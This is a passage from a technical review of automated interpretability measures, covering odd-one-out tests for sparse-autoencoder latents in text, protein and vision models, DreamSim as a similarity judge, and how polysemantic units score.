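Written explanations also influence the trained embedding score indirectly. Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model only on latents that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, which means that a short explanation described them well. This may partly explain why the embedding score's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.50 before training to 0.87 after. The training data probably contained few latents that people can recognise but not easily describe, which a score without explanations should be best at finding.

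The embedding and language-model intruder scores also correlated on other models, at 0.84 for 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and at 0.67 for 230 transcoder latents from Pythia-160M. No people judged these latents. The embedding model had already learned from another transcoder for the same layer of Pythia-160M, but this doesn't seem to have improved its agreement with the language model.

### Latents of a protein-structure model

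Boltz-1 is an openly available model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Jedryszek and Crook tested SAE latents from the middle of its main stack of layers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In each trial, the judge sees stretches of protein written with one letter per amino acid, along with each protein's name and up to five nearby annotations from Swiss-Prot, a protein database. Jedryszek and Crook instructed the judge to begin with the simplest explanation, that the highlighted amino acids are all the same.

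Jedryszek and Crook first checked the judge on 20 latents known to respond to a particular amino acid. It found the intruder in only 17% of trials, about what guessing would give, because its answers were limited to 16 tokens and the software often failed to read the shortened replies. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 97%. They added this check only because an early trial run had produced suspiciously similar scores near chance for every latent. Without the check, they could have concluded that none of the latents were interpretable.

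They also ran trials in which all five stretches came from different latents, so there was no right answer. The judge scored 17%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Changing the wording of the instructions had a much smaller effect than the token limit, with accuracy on the 20 known latents ranging from 85% to 97% across wordings.

In the main study, the judge was right in 34.3% of all trials, and 17 of the 141 latents reached the threshold of 0.5. Jedryszek and Crook chose a range of activation frequencies in which they expected more interpretable latents, so these figures do not describe the SAE as a whole.

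They chose this range after an earlier comparison had failed. That comparison tested whether stable latents, which reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, are more likely to be interpretable. They matched the most and least stable latents by how often each was active, and found no difference in their scores. But the matching had left only very frequently active latents, and almost none of these were clearly interpretable, whether stable or not. A broader sample did show a correlation, partly because latents for single amino acids tend to be both stable and easy to recognise.

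Jedryszek and Crook therefore sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency for the main study. Nine of the 17 stable latents in this sample passed the threshold, compared with eight of the 124 others. However, they acknowledge that they chose this range knowing that stability was likely to matter there. Anyone comparing scores between two groups of latents should check how often the latents in each group are active, since this alone can create or hide a difference.

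### What the protein judge recognised

Jedryszek and Crook then tested how much of the judge's success came from comparing the highlighted letters. They wrote a rule that uses only the mix of highlighted amino acids in each stretch. It found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than Claude. Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude as the judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

In 150 trials, the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other four stretches, so this cue was missing. Claude's accuracy in these trials was 15.3%, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% in the other trials for the same latents. Claude evidently had little success at recognising structure or biological function when the amino acids alone didn't reveal the intruder. The instruction to start with amino-acid identity may have made this worse.

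The judge's other weaknesses were smaller. Its accuracy rose from 28% when the intruder came first in the list to 40% when it came last. Because the order is random, this bias doesn't favour particular latents, but it does add noise. The judge also did better when the intruder had an unusual number of highlights, a cue that added about three percentage points to its overall accuracy.

A latent can pass for a simple reason even if it represents something more specific. One latent that passed responds to histidine, but to only 0.3% of the histidines in the dataset. It was active at nine of the 23 places where histidine is followed by arginine and aspartate, a sequence found in kinases, a family of enzymes. In proteins that contain this sequence, it was active on no other histidine. A judge could find the intruder just by noticing that all the genuine highlights were on H, the letter for histidine.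 A latent that responds to every histidine could pass the same way.

Conversely, another latent failed with a score of 0.42, even though it was active at known zinc-binding sites about six times as often as expected for the amino acids involved. The judge may have found it difficult because the latent responds to histidine, cysteine and some other amino acids, so its highlights do not share a single letter.

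Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same highlighted amino acids as the activating stretches, so that the judge would have to recognise the surrounding structure or function. A similar precaution could help with text. For example, a latent for the word "bank" in financial contexts might need intruders that mention river banks.

### Specialised latents without an intuitive standard

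Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the standard for interpretability, which makes sense for ordinary text. Most people have no relevant intuitions about strings of amino acids, and Jedryszek and Crook used no human judges. A high score in their study means that Claude could find a pattern in the letters and annotations, while a low score could mean either that there is no pattern or that Claude did not recognise it in this format. Boltz-1 predicts three-dimensional shapes, but Claude saw no structural information beyond the annotations. A latent that responds to a particular fold could therefore look meaningless in a list of letters.

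Another option is to use experts. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of SAE latents and judged whether each latent would be active on a given passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 latents came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result shows that latents with high scores can be meaningful to experts, but the study didn't test latents with low scores. The experts' accuracy also depended partly on how good the descriptions were. An intruder test with experts would avoid that problem.

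Existing databases can also serve as a standard. *InterPLM* (2024) compared the units of a protein language model with Swiss-Prot annotations. In each layer, it found up to 2,548 SAE latents but at most 46 neurons that clearly matched a known biological concept. The difference disappeared in control networks with randomised weights. But a database contains only what biologists have already recorded. The study also found a group of latents that matched no Swiss-Prot concept, although they were active on a recognisable family of enzymes. A standard based only on known concepts would reject some of the latents of most interest to researchers who hope to discover new biology with SAEs.

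Jedryszek and Crook instead used annotations to check specific claims about latents that had already passed the intruder test. In a separate step, the language model described each of the 17 latents, usually naming both an amino acid and a context, such as "cysteine in zinc-binding sites". All 17 claims about amino acids were correct. Of the 16 testable claims about context, 11 held up when they compared the latent's active sites with other sites containing the same amino acids. Two of the failures may be due to a lack of data, since they rested on only four and seven active sites.

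These checks are not fully independent, because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen annotations for some of the same proteins, but none of the results changed when Jedryszek and Crook removed those proteins. The context claims are the more informative half, because the intruder test had given little evidence that its judge could recognise context. A high odd-one-out score for a protein latent is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate further, using predictions about new proteins to test what the latent represents.

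## AutoPsych and its two odd-one-out measures

AutoPsych uses image-similarity models such as DreamSim and LPIPS as judges in odd-one-out trials. Issa and colleagues presented it as a poster at the annual meeting of the Vision Sciences Society in May 2026. One measure, O3 (for "Odd-One-Out"), scores the coherence of a single unit's top-activating inputs. The other, cross-O3 or xO3, scores the diversity of a set of units, as a proxy for how many distinct concepts the set covers. (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *auto-psych*, describe an unrelated project in which AI agents develop psychological theories.)

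The poster's abstract appears to be the only public account of AutoPsych. It reports no results, gives no formula for xO3, and does not specify how many inputs a trial contains, where the intruder comes from, or how the judge turns similarities into a choice. Any worked example therefore uses invented numbers to illustrate how such measures could operate, and may differ from what Issa and colleagues did.

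Issa and colleagues argue that experiments with people are the gold standard but too slow, and that automated methods based on language models only cover concepts that can be put into words. They also claim that no rigorous quantitative metrics exist for comparing SAEs with the alternatives. This seems too strong, since the Machine Interpretability Score had already been used in 2024 to compare SAE latents with a network's original units. But that score is computed for each unit separately, so it can't measure the diversity of a set.

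They expect AutoPsych to work for text and biological data as well. This would require a similarity model that matches human judgement in each field. Paulo and Belrose's text-embedding model matched human judgement only after extra training, and people have few intuitions about protein sequences for a model to match.

### A worked trial

Suppose a unit responds to dogs' snouts. A trial contains three of the unit's top-activating photographs and one intruder, a photograph of a harbour crane. The similarity model gives a distance of 0.3 between any two snouts and 0.7 between the crane and each snout. A simple decision rule is to pick the image with the largest mean distance to the others. The crane's mean distance is 0.7 and each snout's is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.43, so the judge correctly picks the crane.

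Now add a fourth top-activating image, a pencil drawing of a snout, which the model places 0.75 from everything else.

| Image | Distances to the other four | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each photographed snout | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Crane (intruder) | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Drawing of a snout | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |

The judge picks the drawing and gets the trial wrong, although the unit responded to a snout in all four images. A person would probably have picked the crane.

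The drawing's effect on the score depends on how often it appears. If it is one of the unit's top 20 images and each trial uses four of them at random, it appears in a fifth of the trials and lowers an otherwise perfect score to 0.80. A two-choice test would be less sensitive to the drawing. As one of nine references, it does little harm, because a new photograph of a snout still resembles the other eight. It can mislead the judge when it is the query, but that happens in only one trial in 20 if the researcher picks queries at random from the same images.

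Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index would also change less, because it averages the similarity of a unit's top images instead of counting right and wrong answers. Adding the drawing to the three snouts raises the mean distance between pairs from 0.3 to 0.525, still well below the 0.7 one might expect for unrelated images.

DreamSim can struggle with drawings. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, tested whether their model could match sketches with photographs of the same object. When they used a sketch to search for photographs, DreamSim sometimes returned pictures with white or grey backgrounds instead of pictures of the object. It did better when they used a photograph to search for sketches, but its recall among the first ten results was only 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the next best model.

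### How many top-activating images to show

Showing more top-activating images makes a unit's theme clearer and lowers the chance of a correct guess. But a larger trial is also more likely to include an outlier such as the drawing. If 5% of a unit's top images are outliers, at least one appears in 10% of trials with two top images, 19% with four and 37% with nine. If the judge fails every trial that contains an outlier, an otherwise perfectly coherent unit can't score above 0.90, 0.81 or 0.63, respectively.

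The abstract describes O3 as a test of "maximally activating inputs", so the score presumably says little about weaker activations.

### Where the intruder comes from

Units that respond to broad categories score well when the intruder is random. Suppose a second unit responds to animals in general, and its top images are 0.5 apart. If the crane is 0.7 from each of four animals, its mean distance to the other images is 0.7, while each animal's is 0.55. The judge picks the crane every time, so the animal unit gets the same perfect score as a unit that responds only to snouts.

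A near-miss intruder makes the test harder. For the snout unit, this could be a dog photographed from behind, at a distance of 0.4 from each of four snouts. Each snout's mean distance from the other images is 0.325, so the judge still finds the intruder, but by a margin of only 0.075, compared with 0.3 for the crane. Ordinary variation between photographs could easily reverse the result. The top images now need to share something more specific than being pictures of dogs.

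Using the judge's own similarity model to find near misses would be a mistake. A collection of 50,000 photographs probably contains an image that doesn't activate the unit but is closer to its top images than they are to each other. If the researcher always chooses the most similar image of this kind, even a highly coherent unit may fail. Class labels or human annotators could provide near misses without this problem, though annotators would cost more.

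The scores from random and near-miss intruders are most useful together. If a unit scores high with random intruders but low with near misses, that would suggest its top images share a broad category and little else the judge can detect.

### How the judge chooses

With three images, picking the one with the largest mean distance to the other two is the same as finding the closest pair and rejecting the remaining image. If $T = d_{12} + d_{13} + d_{23}$ is the sum of the three distances, then image 3 has a total distance of $T - d_{12}$ to the other two, which is the largest of the three totals when images 1 and 2 are the closest pair. With more images, the rule rejects the one whose removal leaves the rest most similar on average.

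Another rule is to pick the image whose nearest neighbour is farthest away, but an accidental resemblance misleads this rule more easily. Suppose the crane and one of the four snouts have the same blue sky behind them, so that those two images are only 0.25 apart, and all other distances are as before. The other three snouts are each 0.3 from their nearest neighbour, so the judge picks one of them instead of the crane. The mean-distance rule would still pick the crane, whose mean distance is 0.59, compared with at most 0.40 for any snout. Neither rule helps with the drawing, which is farther from every photograph than the crane is.

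A graded score would at least soften the effect of such an outlier. If $m_i$ is the mean distance of image $i$ from the others, the judge could give each image the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the judge more decisive. The trial score is the probability of the true intruder. With $\tau = 0.05$, the crane gets 0.99 in the trial with three snouts and 0.32 in the trial with the drawing, where a simple right-or-wrong score would be 1 and 0. The disadvantage is that the result depends on $\tau$, which the researcher would have to fit to human answers, as with the Machine Interpretability Score.

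### How DreamSim learned to judge similarity

LPIPS was trained on small, distorted patches of photographs, whereas Fu and colleagues trained DreamSim on people's judgements of whole images. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 sets of three images, each set from a single prompt that named a category such as a type of flower or food. Mechanical Turk workers saw one image as a reference and chose which of the other two looked more like it.

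Fu and colleagues wanted judgements that people make automatically and agree on. They showed the sets to workers in ten rounds and dropped a set once workers disagreed about it. This left 20,019 sets with an average of seven unanimous votes each, and cost about $4,800.

DreamSim runs an image through three existing vision networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) and joins their outputs into one long list of numbers, $f(x)$. The distance between two images is

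$$d(x, x') = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

Training adjusted less than 1% of the networks' parameters. For each set, let $d_c$ be the distance from the reference to the image that people chose and $d_r$ the distance to the one they rejected. Training minimised

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_r - d_c)\big),$$

which is zero once the chosen image is closer by at least 0.05.

On 2,120 new sets, DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DreamSim's three networks reached 90.8% without training on the human choices, and LPIPS reached 70.7%. Fu and colleagues had removed about 80% of the original sets, mostly because workers disagreed on them, so these figures apply only to clear cases.

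The training task also differs from an O3 trial because all the images in a set belong to the same category, so people could only choose by features such as pose, colour and layout. An O3 judge often has to recognise that photographs belong together even though these features differ. Training on the new judgements reduced the networks' agreement with human choices in the THINGS triplet task. Fu and colleagues suggest that people's automatic judgements depend more on appearance than on category. DreamSim might therefore underrate a unit that responds to vehicles of all kinds. Comparing DreamSim's scores with those of a CLIP model not trained on these judgements would be a useful check.

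DreamSim also depends more on the foreground than on the background. Its choices changed more when Fu and colleagues replaced the main object with noise than when they replaced the background. A unit that responds to grass behind various animals could therefore get a low score even if people would notice the grass. Faces are also a concern, particularly for neuroscientists who study face-selective areas, because less than 0.5% of the training images contain them. Fu and colleagues left out most human categories because the image generator often produced malformed people.

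The best evidence for DreamSim as a judge is still its close agreement with people in the simulated two-choice test. An odd-one-out trial gives it less information. In the two-choice test, DreamSim compares each query with 18 images labelled as strongly or weakly activating, while a trial with five unlabelled images provides only ten pairwise distances. Researchers would need to give people and DreamSim the same odd-one-out trials to find out whether they agree on those too.

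### A benchmark of human odd-one-out choices

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of about a million human choices of the odd one out among three images. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a multimodal language model, agreed with people 62.0% of the time, DreamSim 50.5% and LPIPS 46.2%, where guessing would give 33.3%. People were mostly answering a different question from the one in an O3 trial, so multimodal language models may not outperform DreamSim in O3 trials.

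For each set of images, a language model wrote three variations of the same description, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The variations differed in several ways at once. For example, in a set showing a golden retriever in a park, one image might show the dog lying down, another an overcast sky, and the third autumn trees. Five people then said which image differed most in each of several named aspects, such as pose or lighting, and which looked most different overall.

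The right answer for the same three images therefore changes with the aspect. LPIPS and DreamSim accept only images, so they give the same answer whatever the aspect. Gemini was given the aspect to compare, and it scored 62.0% when it also received all three images together. When it rated the similarity of two images at a time, as LPIPS and DreamSim do, it scored 58.4%.

Wang and colleagues report separate results for the question about overall difference, and these are much better for DreamSim.

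| Judge | All questions | Overall difference only |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' own model | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two images at a time | 58.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three images at once | 62.0% | – |

The overall question is closer to an O3 trial, where nobody tells the judge what to compare. DreamSim came close to the best model on that question, and there is no separate figure for Gemini, so the benchmark is not good evidence that Gemini would be a better O3 judge.

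Agreement here means the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picked the same image as the model. Wang and colleagues compare it with a "human consensus" of 67.5%, the probability that two answers drawn at random from the votes on a question are the same. However, the same person's vote can be drawn twice, which happens about one time in five because each question has at most five votes. Without these cases, two different people would agree roughly 59% of the time, slightly below Gemini's 62.0%. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by consistently choosing the most popular answer. If 80% of people would pick one image and 20% another, two people agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular image agrees with 80% of them.

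The benchmark's images also differ from those in most unit tests. Wang and colleagues avoided random photographs because one of the three would often be an outlier in every respect, or all three would be too different to compare. When a unit's top images look alike, a random intruder is usually such an outlier, so DreamSim should find it more easily than it finds the odd image in the benchmark. Near misses are closer to what Wang and colleagues tested.

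O3 does share one weakness that the benchmark exposes, which is that DreamSim measures each pair of images without regard to the others and can miss what they all have in common. Suppose a unit responds to light coming from the left, and its top images show a face, a teapot, a street and a tree. A person who looks at all four might notice the light, just as people infer an intended theme from a list of words, but DreamSim will probably find every pair dissimilar. Gemini's higher score with three images at once fits with the idea that context helps, although its answer also changed from a rating to a choice.

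Wang and colleagues trained their own model to measure similarity in any aspect the user names, and they suggest it could help interpret a network's features. An O3 judge could use it to test a unit under several aspects, such as lighting, texture and shape. Naming the aspects would bring back some dependence on words, which AutoPsych is meant to avoid. Testing several aspects would also inflate scores if the researcher kept only the best result. With 20 trials per aspect, four top images and ten independent aspects, a guessing judge's best score would average about 0.34 instead of 0.20. Choosing the aspect with half of the trials and scoring the unit with the other half would prevent this inflation.

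### Measuring the diversity of a set of units

If an SAE has a hundred latents that all respond to dogs' snouts, each can get a perfect O3 score, although they cover only one concept. A second SAE whose latents respond to a hundred different things, but with slightly less consistent top images, would have a lower average and so look worse on O3 alone.

The interpretability index also doesn't measure whether a group captures anything new. It hardly changed when Klindt and colleagues used more K-means groups, which shows only that the additional groups were about as coherent as the others.

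Trials that mix images from two units could expose such duplicates. The judge could see four of unit $A$'s top images and one of unit $B$'s. Let $c_{AB}$ be the share of these trials in which the judge picks $B$'s image. If both units respond to snouts, the judge has to guess, and $c_{AB}$ will be about 0.20. If $A$ responds to snouts and $B$ to cranes, $c_{AB}$ will be close to 1. This is one plausible reading of the name "cross-O3", but Issa and colleagues do not describe their procedure.

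Averaging $c_{AB}$ over all pairs would be a poor way to count concepts. Suppose a hundred latents cover ten concepts, with ten latents for each, and the judge is perfect whenever two latents represent different concepts. Most pairs involve different concepts, so the average is 0.93. If the hundred latents instead cover 50 concepts, with two latents for each, the average rises only to 0.99, even though there are five times as many concepts.

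A better approach is to decide for each pair whether the units are duplicates. Let $z_{AB} = 1$ if the judge finds $B$'s image in fewer than half of the trials and 0 otherwise, and let $z_{AA} = 1$ for each unit compared with itself. For $n$ units, the effective number of concepts is

$$N = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{A}\sum_{B} z_{AB}}.$$

If all hundred latents are snout latents, every $z_{AB}$ is 1, so $N = 1$. If they form ten groups of ten, the sum is $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$, so $N = 10$. If all hundred are different, $N = 100$.

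The cut-off at one half keeps small errors from adding up over thousands of pairs. A graded overlap, $(1 - c_{AB})/0.8$, would run from 0 for a perfect judge to 1 for one who guesses. With this measure, a judge who missed 5% of intruders would give every pair an overlap of 0.0625, and $N$ for a hundred entirely different latents would fall from 100 to 14.

It makes sense to calculate diversity only for units that have already passed O3. If $A$'s top images have nothing in common, the judge can't find $B$'s image among them even when the two units respond to different things. A hundred incoherent latents would therefore seem to be duplicates and count as one concept.

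The scores can also depend on which unit supplies the intruder. If $A$ responds to dogs of any breed and $B$ only to pugs, a pug is hard to find among four assorted dogs, but an Alsatian is easy to find among four pugs. A large difference between $c_{AB}$ and $c_{BA}$ could therefore mean that one unit's concept is a special case of the other's.

Cross trials would also have to relax the usual rule that an intruder must not activate the tested unit. Two exact copies respond to the same images, so under that rule neither can supply an intruder for the other. Their activations already show that they are duplicates, so no judge is needed. Cross trials are more useful when units respond to different images that look alike.

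SAEs can produce units of this kind. In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on synthetic data containing shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips. In one outcome, which Goodfire calls "shattering", each latent covers a single spot on a shape, and many latents together cover the whole shape. In a vision model, the equivalent might be latents that each respond to snouts at a particular angle. Few images would strongly activate more than one of these latents, so comparing activations would not show that they are related, but a similarity model might rate their top images as very similar.

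Whether such latents should count as one concept or several depends on the purpose, but the choice of judge partly determines how they are counted. DreamSim's choices changed little when Fu and colleagues mirrored the reference image, so it would probably treat snouts facing left and right as the same concept. A researcher studying how a network represents orientation would need a judge more sensitive to it.

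Comparing all pairs is feasible for small sets of latents. A hundred latents form 9,900 ordered pairs, so 20 trials per pair makes 198,000 trials. DreamSim needs to process each image only once, and the distances are then quick to calculate. Using a language model as the judge for the same number of trials would cost about $1,000 at the price Jedryszek and Crook paid for protein sequences, and images may cost more.

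An SAE with 32,000 latents has about a billion ordered pairs, so a researcher could test only some of them. Testing random pairs would reveal a large group of snout latents but would almost always miss an isolated pair of duplicates. Comparing each latent with the few whose top images are most similar to its own would find more of these isolated duplicates.

Even a perfect count of distinct concepts would not measure how much of the network they cover. An SAE could have a thousand coherent, distinct latents and still miss most of what the layer represents. To detect that, a researcher would also need to check how accurately the SAE reconstructs the layer's activations.

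## What score a unit with several meanings receives

In simple cases, a polysemantic unit scores well above chance on an odd-one-out test, even though its top-activating inputs do not all look alike.

### A unit that responds to cats and cars

Suppose half of a unit's top-activating photographs show cats and the other half show cars. Each trial uses four of them, picked at random, and an intruder that resembles neither the cats nor the cars, such as a loaf of bread. The distance between two photographs is 0.3 if they show the same kind of thing and 0.7 otherwise. The judge picks the photograph with the largest mean distance to the others and guesses if there is a tie.

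Four photographs, each of a cat or a car, can come in 16 equally likely sequences. Two sequences contain only one kind, eight contain three of one kind and one of the other, and six contain two of each.

| Split | Probability | Intruder's mean distance | Largest mean distance of a top image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 3–1 | 0.500 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 2–2 | 0.375 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 |

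In a 3–1 trial, the lone car is as far from everything as the loaf is, so the judge has to guess between them. In a 2–2 trial, every cat and every car has a partner and only the loaf has none. The expected score is

$$0.125 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.375 \times 1 = 0.75,$$

far above the chance level of 0.20.

An even mix is the worst case. If a share $p$ of the top images show cats, the judge still errs only in half of the 3–1 trials, so

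$$s(p) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[4p^3(1-p) + 4p(1-p)^3\right].$$

A unit with 90% cats scores 0.85 and one with 70% cats scores 0.76. With this judge and intruder, no unit with two meanings scores below 0.75, and an even mix scores almost the same as one with 70% cats.

With two top images per trial and $m$ equally common meanings, the two images match with probability $1/m$, and the judge is right. Otherwise all three images are unrelated, and the judge is right one time in three:

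$$s = \frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{1}{3}.$$

Rescaling this score so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 gives exactly $1/m$ for a unit with $m$ equally common meanings. If the meanings are not equally common, the rescaled score is the sum of their squared shares.

With four top images, if $j$ of them have no partner, the judge guesses among $j + 1$ images. Adding up the possible splits gives

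$$s = \frac{1 + 5(m-1) + 2(m-1)(m-2) + \tfrac{1}{5}(m-1)(m-2)(m-3)}{m^3}.$$

| Equally common meanings | Two top images | Four top images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Chance level | 0.33 | 0.20 |

A unit with three unrelated meanings would, on average, pass the 0.5 cut-off that Jedryszek and Crook used for protein latents. Even a unit with ten meanings scores above chance, although 20 trials would be too few to show this.

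The score depends heavily on the intruder. Suppose the intruder is a dog, at a distance of 0.5 from each cat and 0.7 from each car. With three cats and a car, the judge now always picks the car. With three cars and a cat, the cat and the dog tie, so the judge is right half the time. With two of each, the dog ties with both cars, so the judge is right a third of the time. The cat-and-car unit's score falls from 0.75 to 0.38, while a unit that responds only to cats still scores 1. The test therefore detects a mixture much better when the intruder resembles one of the unit's meanings than when it is unrelated to them.

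### What the mean can hide

A unit with a single meaning could also score 0.75 if the judge missed a quarter of the intruders for other reasons. The two cases differ in where the errors fall. For the cat-and-car unit, every error occurs in a 3–1 trial, when the judge picks the lone image instead of the intruder. Suppose the judge makes five errors in 20 trials, ten of which are 3–1 trials. If the errors were unrelated to the split, there would be only a 1.6% chance that all five fell in those ten trials. A researcher who keeps the result of each trial and knows which images belong together can therefore detect a mixture even with a short test.

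When one meaning dominates a unit's top images, counting how often the judge wrongly picks each image can reveal the minority. If 90% of the top images show cats and the rest show cars, the judge picks a given car in 36% of the trials that include it, but a given cat in only about one in 2,000. The mean score is still 0.85, which is high and doesn't show that the errors fall mostly on the cars. Unrelated outliers, such as a single pencil drawing among photographs, produce the same pattern. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can put two of the often-rejected images in the same trial. Two cars match each other, so the judge finds the intruder, but two unrelated outliers leave the judge with three candidates, since neither outlier matches any other image.

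How a researcher samples the top inputs can completely hide a mixture. Paulo and Belrose take all four activating texts in a trial from the same activation decile. If a latent responded to one topic in its upper five deciles and to another in its lower five, no trial would mix the topics, and the latent could score 1. Their variant with an intruder from another decile would reveal the mixture, because the judge would find a weak intruder among strong texts and a strong one among weak texts. In their data, accuracy was high only for weak intruders among strong texts, so such a clean division is probably not typical of their latents.

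### Sorting the top inputs into groups

Researchers can also look for several meanings directly by sorting a unit's top inputs into groups. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this for a late layer with 2,048 channels in Inception V3, a vision network. They took the 100 photographs that most activated a channel and compared the whole layer's activations for each pair. To find the number of groups, they started with each photograph in its own group and merged the closest groups until the remaining ones were farther apart than a chosen threshold. They then ran K-means with that number of groups and dropped outliers and groups with fewer than five photographs.

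One channel's top images formed a group of apples and a group of sports scenes. A third group, with three photographs of net-like patterns, was too small to keep. Only 52 of the 100 photographs remained after these steps, so the two labels leave out almost half of the channel's top images. Another channel responded to many kinds of elliptical objects, and its images formed a single group.

The number of groups depends on the threshold. A third channel responded to underwater scenes. Its images split into scuba divers and scenes such as coral at the threshold O'Mahony and colleagues used, but formed one group at a higher threshold. Counting meanings this way requires deciding how different two things must be to count as separate, just as an odd-one-out test requires deciding how similar the intruder may be.

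O'Mahony and colleagues also ran an odd-one-out test in which the intruder could come from another group of the same neuron, such as a car among cats. Eight people, three of them experts, each answered four such questions, all correctly. With only 32 answers, the true error rate could still be several percent. The test used the images with the highest values along each group's average direction, which should be more uniform than the neuron's own top images. The design is still useful because if judges find intruders from one group among images from another, and both groups activate the unit, the unit responds to at least two things that look different.

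In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) scored neurons by grouping their top images. They cropped each neuron's 100 top images to the part that mattered for the neuron, measured the distances between the crops with CLIP, and divided the crops into two groups with K-means. The score is the mean distance between images in different groups minus the mean distance within groups. In the cat-and-car example, this is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer had notably high scores. One of them responded both to dog faces and to text or horizontal lines.

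Interpreting the difference requires the overall distance too. If all top images show cats, the distances between and within groups are both 0.3, and if no two images have anything in common, both are 0.7. The difference is zero in both cases, although the odd-one-out score would be 1 for the first unit and 0.20 for the second. K-means finds some way to divide any set of images, so small positive differences mean little. Two groups can also be too few. One ResNet-50 neuron apparently had three meanings, and splitting its images into two groups hardly reduced the distances within groups.

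Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, group inputs by how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the neuron's activation. They use an algorithm that finds dense clusters without fixing the number of groups and leaves ambiguous cases unassigned. They then split the neuron into subunits, one per group, whose activations add up exactly to the neuron's original activation.

Bağcı and colleagues compared 12 ways to represent a layer of DINOv2, and the rankings changed with the measure. A variant of non-negative matrix factorisation came first when three vision-language models ranked the coherence of top images, but fifth when they measured coherence with DINOv2's own representation. It came seventh on a third measure, which tests how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over the whole dataset. Their own method came second on the first measure and first on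 the other two.

### Mixtures and the average score of a layer

Klindt and colleagues give a theoretical reason for measuring the average interpretability of an SAE's latents, which they propose as a substitute for checking directly whether the latents match the features that the network represents. Researchers can make that check with simulated data, but in a real network the true features are unknown.

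Identifiability theory studies when a model must recover the variables behind its data. One result is that, under idealised conditions, a network trained to classify objects represents these variables linearly. Its activations are then $y = \Phi z$, where $\Phi$ is a matrix and $z$ lists the variables, or features. If only $K$ of $N$ features are present at a time, sparse coding can recover them from $K \log(N/K)$ neurons, up to a constant factor. With a million features and 50 present at once, this is about 500 neurons times the constant.

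Now let $I(u)$ be the interpretability of unit $u$, from 0 to 1, and let the interpretability of a set of $M$ units be the average. Klindt and colleagues assume that every true feature has $I = 1$, and that for any two different features $z_i$ and $z_j$,

$$I(a z_i + b z_j) < 1 .$$

Here $a$ and $b$ must both be nonzero, since otherwise the "mixture" is just one of the features. Almost any linear transformation of the features mixes them, which lowers the average. Reordering the features does not lower it. This is appropriate because sparse coding can return the right features in any order. A higher average would therefore suggest that the latents are closer to the true features.

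In the abstract of the journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) give these measures the more modest and more defensible role of assessing whether the extracted features align with concepts people can interpret.

Mixing lowers the cat-and-car unit's score from 1 to 0.75, which fits the assumption about mixtures. The finding by Colin and colleagues that people did better with dictionary directions than with neurons also fits it. Older evidence is harder to interpret. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random directions. If each neuron had represented one feature, random directions, which mix neurons, should have looked less interpretable. Either the neurons were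 already mixtures, or looking at examples was too crude to detect the difference.

A mixture can also get a perfect odd-one-out score, so the measured score may not match the $I$ of the theory. Suppose a unit adds the full cat feature to half of the car feature, and both features range from 0 to 1. The clearest car gives an activation of only 0.5, so if there are enough clear cats, all the top images show cats. A test that uses only those images would give the unit a score of 1.

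When a unit responds to several features that sometimes occur together, its score can also rise simply because the researcher searched more images. Suppose cats and cars each appear in 1% of photographs, independently of each other, and a unit adds the two features equally. A collection of 50,000 photographs contains about five with both a cat and a car. These five activate the unit most, and the rest of its top 20 show one or the other. In a collection of a million, about 100 photographs contain both, so all of the top 20 would show a cat with a car. The unit would then look like a coherent detector of the combination, even though it also responds to a cat or a car alone.

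A unit that mixes related features is a third exception. If it combines a poodle feature and a beagle feature, its top images all show dogs, and a judge would spot a loaf of bread among them every time. Such mixtures may be common. The same essay describes a study by Mu and Andreas (2020) in which some neurons in vision models seemed to respond to related concepts, others to combinations of concepts, and a substantial fraction to seemingly unrelated concepts. An odd-one-out test with random intruders would mostly detect multiple meanings in the last group.

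The argument supports only the conclusion that a low average is a sign of mixing, provided the judge can recognise the true features. A high average would not rule out duplicated or missing features, even if every mixture scored below 1.

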